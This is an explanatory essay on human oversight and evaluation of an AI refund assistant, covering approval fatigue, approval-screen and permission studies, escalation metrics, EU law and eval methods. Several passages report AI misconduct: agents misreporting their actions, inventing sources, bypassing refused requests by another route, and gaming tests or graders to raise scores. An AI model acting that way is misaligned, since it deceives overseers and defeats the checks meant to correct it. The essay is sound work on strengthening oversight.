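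With the first note, staff would have to ask for the order number again and wouldn't know that the courier disputes the customer's account. "Being sorted" might also mean that the assistant has promised her the money. Staff need to know about promises because a company may have to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed.

The better note deliberately leaves out any recommendation, because people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this effect, called anchoring, along with other biases.

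The harness should copy the order, the payment, the courier's record and the failed lookups into the handover directly from the database and the tool results. Agents sometimes misreport their own actions, so the model should write only the parts that need prose, such as the customer's account of the problem.

### Why a person may add little

People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. After many similar requests, they may also stop paying close attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). If approvals become a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it does under the company's policy.

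The best evidence on approval habits comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands or changing files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

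These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. That rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests may be fine. Respondents also adjusted their attention to the risk, and 77% checked more carefully when an action would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges. But deadlines can override this caution. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a case where they had three hours to deliver some work.

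Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set. The refund assistant could similarly offer £140 in store credit after staff reject a £140 refund. The approval screen should therefore let staff choose whether to reject only the refund or all compensation.

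Reviewing finished work has its own problems. At the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reported hour-long interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it ran. When reviewing, they used four shortcuts:

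- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, "and they looked legit". Such a review can't be worth much, however conscientious the reviewer. The same applies when a new support worker has to approve a split payment without ever having handled one.

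Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, which may explain why they rarely watched the agents run. People supervising longer tasks may behave differently.

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that these problems get worse with time. They draw on earlier research, including the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system handles more of the routine work, people get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. At the shop, support staff who no longer process ordinary refunds might find it harder to recognise an unusual one. If the developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success, they may end up making the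 product better at getting approved. Its summaries could become more confidently worded and easier to skim while its decisions stay the same.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how fast skills fade. Much of their evidence on skill loss comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, and they describe some of it as initial. Passi also co-wrote the study of developers, so the two papers aren't fully independent. The argument is still a good reason for the shop to have every support worker process a few ordinary refunds each week without the assistant, even though it isn't good evidence that their skills would otherwise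 collapse.

### Do better approval screens help?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when the approval screen contains more information. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
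| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. The shop has a similar case in the customer who hears that a £140 refund needs approval and asks for £99 instead. Suppose she gets the £99 and asks for the other £41 the next day, and staff must approve this request because any second refund on an order needs approval. A screen that shows only "Refund £41" gives them no reason to hesitate. A better screen would add, "With yesterday's £99, this brings refunds on the order to £140."

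Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around their combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Better screens also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate actions, which matters when errors are rare. Suppose a shop has 100 refunds a week to approve and four of them are wrong. At the study's rates, staff with the barest screen would catch about two of the wrong refunds and refuse eight good ones. With the best screen, they would catch three and refuse about 14 good ones. The shop should therefore have a second person check rejected refunds before telling the customer. The real catch rate may also be lower, because people who rarely see an error probably look less hard than volunteers who saw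 one in half their cases.

Staff also need enough time to use the information. Someone with ten minutes for 40 approvals has 15 seconds for each, which is less than volunteers typically took with the screen that showed the least information.

In a separate part of the study, the monitoring program behind the best screen blocked suspicious actions automatically and did better than people. Unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%, though the blocking slightly hindered legitimate work. The shop's refund tool could likewise add up all the refunds on an order before applying the £100 limit.

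### Would fewer requests make people more careful?

Asking less often is an obvious remedy for approval fatigue. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

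People who set rules saw about 11 requests, compared with 18 for people who decided every time, but they blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. When asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the other group. They may have felt that their rules were already protecting them, though the study didn't test that explanation.

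The comparison has some weaknesses. Ting Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people consider requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Even those who decided every time let through four in ten unwanted actions.

Companies also cut the number of approval requests by limiting what an agent can reach. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can act freely, reduced permission prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. Other methods, such as an "always allow" button, just let the agent do more without approval. The shop would do the same if it raised its approval limit from £100 to £150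 because staff were tired of the requests.

The shop can also measure how carefully its staff check cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called canaries, among the real cases. The engineer could add two wrong refunds a week to the approval queue and have the harness block them even if somebody approves them. If staff catch 15 of the first 20, the catch rate is 75%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Other warning signs are approvals that get faster while the cases get harder, and staff who stop opening the photos. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. The shop should tell staff about the planted cases and use the results to change workloads and screens, not to rank people.

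### Does a low escalation rate mean good service?

An assistant that rarely passes customers to staff may be solving their problems or making it hard for them to reach anyone. Here are two invented assistants that each handle 3,000 requests a week:

| Number of customers who | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| went through to staff | 90 | 90 |
| asked for a person | 70 | 400 |
| asked for a person and reached one | 70 | 60 |
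| left without an answer | 60 | 420 |
| wrote again within a week | 150 | 390 |

Both assistants escalate 3% of requests, so both would score 97% on "containment", the share of requests that never reach staff. Only the other rows show that assistant B is keeping people from reaching staff when they need to. CX Foundation (2026) warns that service suffers when companies treat containment as a goal rather than a measure.

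The best-known dispute over handing customers to a human concerns Klarna, a Swedish payments company. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that by May 2024 Klarna's AI assistant was helping with two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna estimated that the assistant would improve its profit by $40 million that year. But in May 2025, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too heavily on cost had led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, and Klarna began hiring.

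Many headlines treated this as proof that the AI had failed, but Siemiatkowski says in OODAloop's *Klarna CEO* that AI is getting more of the customer service work. The hiring plan is compatible with that. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the new staff would log in remotely when they wanted to work, and Klarna hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. CX Dive describes a later version of the plan in which AI answers the easy questions, human help becomes a "VIP experience", and Klarna recruits some staff from its customers.

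Klarna's figures cover how much work the assistant took on and what the company expected to save, but not how many customers got their problems solved or whether satisfaction rose after Klarna hired more people. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is significant because it goes against his earlier publicity, but it is one executive's judgement. The case is better evidence that a company can regret focusing on cost than that AI support works or fails.

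The Taobao experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence because it measured both ratings and repeat contacts. When nobody took over, ratings fell but repeat contacts didn't clearly change, so a shop that tracked only repeat contacts would have missed the dissatisfaction.

### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It almost certainly wouldn't cover an assistant that issues refunds for kettles. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it.

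Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet apply even to high-risk systems. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the law's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) sets the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems at 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

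A more modest duty applies to ordinary systems too. The amended Article 4, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. If the shop used its assistant in the EU, training support staff to recognise the assistant's typical mistakes would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

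Other EU laws give people access to a human in some situations. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. That could cover a refused loan but probably not a refused £38 refund. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediary services to give users a way to make contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which applies from 19 June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance. When the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers have a right to human intervention, mainly before they sign the contract.

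### Learning from what staff decide

When staff settle a case, the engineer can learn from their decision what the assistant should have done. *AI Evals* recommends continuing the trace past the handover until the customer's problem is resolved. The trace should record the reason for the handover, the information passed on, the wait, what the person did, and whether they had enough context.

Suppose a support worker finds the courier's photo of the missing coffee machine, sees that it shows the wrong door, and refunds the £140. The engineer can turn this into a test case where the photo lookup fails and the assistant has to transfer the case with a complete note. If the shop later lets the assistant refund such cases itself, the engineer can add a second where the lookup works and the photo shows the wrong door.

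A staff decision isn't always the right answer for a test. A support worker might refund a loyal customer on day 31 as a favour, but that doesn't mean the assistant should do the same for everybody. An approval given after three seconds is also weak evidence that the refund was correct. The payments expert should therefore confirm each decision before it enters the evaluation dataset.

A bigger problem is that staff label only the cases that reach them. In the earlier cost example, the shop hands over the 180 riskiest of its 3,000 weekly requests. The assistant would have got about 42 of those wrong (23%). It also gets about 45 of the other 2,820 wrong, but nobody labels those. Without any handovers, its overall error rate would be 2.9%. An engineer who relied on staff decisions would greatly overestimate that rate and never see more than half of the errors. A new confidence signal tuned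 only on these labels would tend to miss the same kinds of errors as the current one, because the labels include no examples of them.

The engineer can correct the estimate by also labelling a random sample of the sessions the assistant closed, then weighting each group by its share of all requests:

error rate = share handed over × error rate among those + share closed × error rate in the sample

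If two of 100 sampled sessions contain errors, the estimated overall error rate is 0.06 × 23% + 0.94 × 2%, or about 3.3%. The estimate is rough because, with two errors in 100, the true rate among closed sessions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%.

To calculate the error rate among the cases handed over, the engineer also has to know what the assistant would have done with them. The harness can have the assistant record its proposed decision before each transfer and hide it until the support worker has decided, so that the proposal doesn't bias the worker's label.

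The shop could also send staff a random 1% of the requests the assistant would otherwise handle alone, before it takes any action. That would be about 28 requests a week, costing about £170 at £6 each. Staff could correct any mistakes before any money was paid out, and they would get some ordinary refunds to practise on.

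## Does the work pay off, and how much of it can AI do?

Reading traces, labelling sessions and maintaining test cases take up staff time at the shop every week. Some practitioners consider this work the main way to improve an AI product. Others rely more on using the product themselves, on intuition and on A/B tests. AI can now do part of the work, which changes what it costs and what can go wrong.

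### What the two sides argue

Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, blames the lack of a robust evaluation system for almost all the unsuccessful products he has seen. When Husain was a guest on Lenny's Podcast (*Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, 2025), host Lenny Rachitsky called building evals "the highest ROI activity you can engage in" (ROI means return on investment).

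Anthropic argues that when users report that an agent feels worse, a team without evals has to guess whether they are right, reproduce the problem by hand, and hope the fix breaks nothing else. It also says that such a team faces weeks of testing when a better model comes out, while competitors with evals can upgrade in days.

The best example on the other side is Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. According to Willison's notes on a recorded discussion, new features go to Anthropic's employees first, and the team releases only those they keep using. Cline, an open-source coding-agent company, also began with informal judgement, because the standard tests didn't seem to measure what its users did day to day. AI Engineer (2026) reports that Cline's Khan heard similar views from the team behind OpenAI's Codex. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) also cites Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti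 Badam, who have shipped more than fifty AI products for companies and are "noticeably less enthusiastic" about evals.

Real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call*, a developer asks an agent about a conference, and the agent names speakers who weren't in its data, including one who doesn't exist. It then says the names came from a tool. The trace shows that the tool ran, but that tool doesn't return speakers. The developer thinks an eval would probably have caught this, but doubts they would have thought to write one.

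In practice the two sides do similar things. Anthropic accepts that teams get surprisingly far at first with manual testing, use by their own staff, and intuition. The Claude Code team added evals later, first for concise answers and file edits, then for harder things like over-engineering. Cline eventually found that dismissing the available measurements wasn't enough. Husain and Shankar don't want teams to begin with infrastructure. In *AI Evals*, they recommend spending at least half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, which a sceptic might call intuition. *We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too* suggests starting with as few as five examples and using them alongside human judgement.

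Companies disagree about how much an evaluation score should count. daily.dev's *Making AI work through eval hygiene* recommends blocking a release if the regression score is bad. The software company Slite treats its scores as a signal for developers, because its outputs vary between runs and quality trades off against speed and cost.

For the refund assistant, the best method depends on the problem:

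| Problem | Use by staff | A/B test | Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a refund twice after a timeout | Staff would rarely meet a timeout | About three cases in four weeks in each half of the customers | Appears within a few runs with a stand-in tool |
| Sounds cold to customers | Staff may notice | Ratings would probably show it | Works only after someone has defined "cold" |
| Invents a returns address | Staff may notice if they check it | Ratings may not fall until parcels go missing | Works only if someone thought to test for it |

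Staff use is an unusually good way to test Claude Code, because Anthropic's programmers write code all day and can tell when the agent does it badly. The shop's staff seldom need refunds, so the shop would learn little from their use of its assistant. Customers who do need refunds can't easily switch to a different assistant, so the shop would also learn little from how many keep using it. It therefore has more reason than Anthropic to write tests early.

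### How good is the evidence of benefit?

Much of the published evidence consists of companies describing what they built. Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent edits videos, tests whether the agent breaks anything, does what the user asked, and does it well. Descript moved from grading by hand to using AI judges that people check periodically. Bolt started building evals later, when many people already used its agent. In three months it built a system that runs the agent, analyses its code, tests the resulting apps with a browser agent, and uses AI judges for criteria such as whether the agent followed instructions. Anthropic doesn't report how often either agent failed before this work or whether users met fewer failures afterwards, so the accounts are evidence that both companies thought evals were worth building, but not that the evals improved their products.

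Where companies do give figures, these are often about the speed of testing. Langfuse, which makes monitoring and testing software, reports that its customer Slite can test new ideas about 12 times as often as before. *Evals for Taste* (De Jonghe, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that measures the quality, cost and speed of a slide-making agent within six hours of a model change. Faster testing improves a product only if some of the ideas are good and the tests show which ones. Catasta and Moran (2026) say in *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* that most teams can't build evals that predict how a model will do in live use.

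Selection is another problem, because Husain is a consultant and probably sees more failing products than most people do. Even if every failed product he saw lacked robust evaluation, we would also need to know how many successful products lacked it. Most of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set, which shows that products can reach customers without one. This doesn't refute Husain, since those teams evaluated their agents in other ways. Software vendors also choose which customers to write about, and they have little reason to pick one whose product didn't improve.

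Without a baseline, even a real improvement is hard to explain. Suppose the shop starts using evals in April, after its worst month, and the share of customers who write again falls from 8% to 6% by July. The share might have fallen without the evals, because a very bad month is usually followed by a better one, and the supplier may have released a better model in May.

A before-and-after eval score can mislead too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic found that a new model scored nine points higher than its predecessor on data-analysis tasks. In the traces, Buleandra saw that the new model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. Once Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

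Two controlled comparisons support parts of the method. In the CheckList user study, a structured way of writing tests helped people find more bugs, and in Cemri and colleagues' experiment, a list of known failures helped a coding agent solve more tasks. Neither followed a live product over time. A company with a dozen AI products could run a better test by randomly assigning reliability engineers to six teams this quarter, having the other six wait until the next, and comparing how often customers write in again.

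Until there is more evidence like that, the shop can work out whether each test is worth its cost. An AI judge needs labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so Husain and Shankar reserve judges for failures that persist after the team has fixed its prompts. Suppose a judge for repeated questions takes 20 hours to build and an hour a week to maintain. At £40 an hour, that costs £2,880 in the first year. If repeated questions cost the shop £225 a week and the judge helps the engineer halve them, the shop saves about £5,850 that year. For a failure that costs £10 a week, the same judge would lose money even if it helped the engineer eliminate the failure completely.

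### Reading traces and grouping failures

*Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a September test of an Anthropic plugin that finds failures, writes evals for them and then improves the product against those evals. Husain and a colleague, Isaac Flath, gave it conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. It found problems with formatting, voice calls and handovers to staff that other automatic tools Husain had tried had missed. He called it the strongest result he had seen from a tool that looks for failures in one go.

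The plugin was worse at helping people decide what to do about the failures. It prompted the two reviewers to choose a failure to turn into an eval, and recommended one involving the rules for transferring calls, before they had read any conversations, so they couldn't tell whether that failure was real or important. It then had them check its labels by reading long text files and reporting corrections in a separate chat. Husain decided not to use the plugin yet, though he expected it to change soon because its developer had promised to act on the criticism. This was an informal trial on one product, and Husain teaches a method that competes with the tool. He also didn't count the failures the plugin missed, so the trial doesn't show how much a team would overlook by relying on it.

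*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Shankar's Error Discovery tool, in which a person reviews the traces first. As the reviewer writes notes, an AI agent updates the list of failure modes and checks earlier traces for each new pattern. If the reviewer notices on the fortieth trace that the assistant counted the 30 days from the wrong date, the agent looks for the same error in the first 39. It also uses the notes so far to choose which trace the reviewer should read next, a technique called active learning. This saves reading time, but the shop still needs a random sample to estimate how common each failure is.

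AI can also scan sessions that nobody would otherwise read. Langfuse says a background agent at Slite reads a sample of live traces and writes up anything noteworthy, good or bad, for a developer to review. Arize suggests using a cheap model to group similar sessions and find ones that succeeded in a suspicious way.

When a model groups failures, it can hide one that someone has already found. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that files users' complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, so nobody notices how often the product responds slowly. A model might also group "the app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", although they need different fixes. That source is more than a year old and newer models may group better, but the panel of models that Cemri and colleagues tested fell well short of perfect agreement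 with human engineers.

### Writing test cases and grading answers

Coding agents can now draft whole test cases. *Towards Automating Eval Engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a LangChain tool that reads a product's code and traces, suggests abilities to test, and asks the user which ones matter. It then writes the task, a test environment and a grader. For the refund assistant, it might ask whether to replace the payment system with a stand-in, since a test shouldn't move real money. LangChain reports that people accepted far more of the test cases when the tool interviewed them than when it wrote everything at once, but gives no figures.

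The first grader it wrote was rarely the final one. Running the test often revealed ways an agent could get full marks without doing the task properly, such as citing many irrelevant sources or claiming an action it never took. Databricks also makes a tool that writes test sets and graders from traces, and calls the result a "starting point" for engineers, not "auto-evaluation". The tools in Husain and Shankar's *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* can generate varied test inputs, draft a judge's prompt, or look for problems in a team's existing evals.

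Husain's trial shows why an engineer should read the grader before using it. The plugin combined four checks into one verdict on whether the leasing assistant had transferred a call properly, so a failed verdict wouldn't show which check had failed. Three of the checks, such as whether the assistant spoke during the transfer, needed only ordinary code. The fourth, whether it had asked for confirmation exactly once, needed an AI judge.

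Even with a well-built grader, how well AI grades depends heavily on the question, as the earlier studies of AI judges found.

### Finding the cause and proposing a fix

Suppose the order lookup tool returns the order date under the label `date`. The assistant mistakes it for the delivery date and, six steps later, refuses a valid refund. The refusal is easy to spot, but the fault is in the tool's label.

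Researchers call the automatic search for such faults "failure attribution." Given the trace of a failed run, a model has to identify the part of the system responsible and the step where the error occurred. Getting both right is hard. A model that identified the right part in 70% of runs, and the right step in half of those, would get both right in only 35% of runs. The last step before the failure is usually a bad guess, since the original error tends to occur early in the run.

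An engineer can check a proposed cause by correcting the suspected step and replaying the session from there. If the assistant approves the refund in nine of ten replays with the right delivery date, and in one of ten without it, the diagnosis is probably correct. Replaying is more reliable than asking the agent to explain itself. When the developer in Sentry's example asked the agent where it had found a speaker, it invented a source.

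*What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* advised teams in August 2025 to have people identify the causes of failures, because a model may miss patterns such as a bug that appears only when users paste data from Excel. Several products now automate this work. VentureBeat's *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically* describes a LangChain product that monitors live traces for errors, failed checks, unusual behaviour and unhappy users. Datadog, a monitoring company, has a tool that sorts failures by cause, shows the evidence and, if it has access to the product's code, proposes specific changes. Engineers still decide which failures matter most and which traces become test cases.

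AI already writes many of the product changes at the most advanced companies. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Tag, which takes requests in Slack, now completes 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes, and that people still review the critical ones. That figure covers all kinds of changes, so it doesn't show how often AI can find and fix a failure in a live agent.

The next step is to let a coding agent keep changing a product until its scores rise. In *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, Ryhl (2026) calls for evals designed for this purpose. The coding agent may exploit any weakness in the tests, such as a lack of cases where the assistant should issue a refund. The shop should keep some cases hidden from the agent and have a person read the agent's changes.

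### Can a model work out what the shop wants?

Husain and Shankar argue for keeping people involved mainly because a language model "cannot read your mind". They expect this to remain true however good models become, because someone will still have to check that a product solves the right problem. Criteria drift partly supports this, because people who discover what they want only by seeing outputs can't tell a model in advance.

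One reply is that stronger models can infer most of what a product's owners want. Willison's notes offer some indirect evidence. The Claude Code team recently cut its agent's standing instructions by 80% and no longer considers examples best practice for models such as Claude Fable 5. Long lists of prohibitions can even worsen the newest models' results.

But many programmers agree on what good code looks like, and models have been trained on a great deal of it. A model can probably also infer that customers dislike sending the same photo twice. It has much less information when a customer returns two £60 lamps and the shop hasn't decided whether its £100 limit applies to each item or to the whole request. It could make a sensible guess, but the best it can do is notice that the rule is unclear and ask the shop, as LangChain's tool does when it interviews its user.

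The shop could measure how well a model predicts the expert's verdicts on 100 new sessions. Suppose the model matches the expert on 78 of the 80 sessions that the written policy clearly covers, but on only 11 of the other 20. The shop could then let the model label the sessions that the policy clearly covers, with occasional checks, and save the expert's time for the rest.

### Shared blind spots

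The more of these tasks one model does, the more likely it is that a single misunderstanding will affect all of them. Suppose a model reads "refunds within 30 days" as 30 days from the order, when the shop means 30 days from delivery. It wrongly refuses some refunds on late parcels when it acts as the assistant, puts the same mistake in the answer key when it writes the tests, and passes the refusals when it acts as the judge. If an engineer then corrects the assistant, it will fail the tests, and a coding agent told to raise the score may put the error back.

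Testing the judge against human labels protects the shop only if the labelled sessions include the shared mistake often enough. Suppose the assistant fails in 150 sessions a week. In 50 of them it miscounts the days, and the judge misses every one. The judge catches 80% of the other 100, so it catches 80 of the 150 failures, or 53%. If a model helped choose the labelled sessions, it may have missed date errors too, leaving, say, only two among 50 labelled failures. The judge would then catch about 38 of those 50, and the shop would believe it catches 76% of all failures.

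Adding a second judge may not help. If it misreads the policy in the same way, both judges will agree on all 50 wrong refusals, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but the shop would have to check that on its own sessions.

The shop needs some checks that don't depend on a model's reading of the policy. Code can compare each refusal with the delivery date in the database. The payments expert can write the answer key for cases that involve dates, and read a few random traces every week before seeing any AI's notes on them. The shop can also review cases where customers come back a few days after a refusal, since someone whose parcel arrived late will often know that the assistant got the date wrong.
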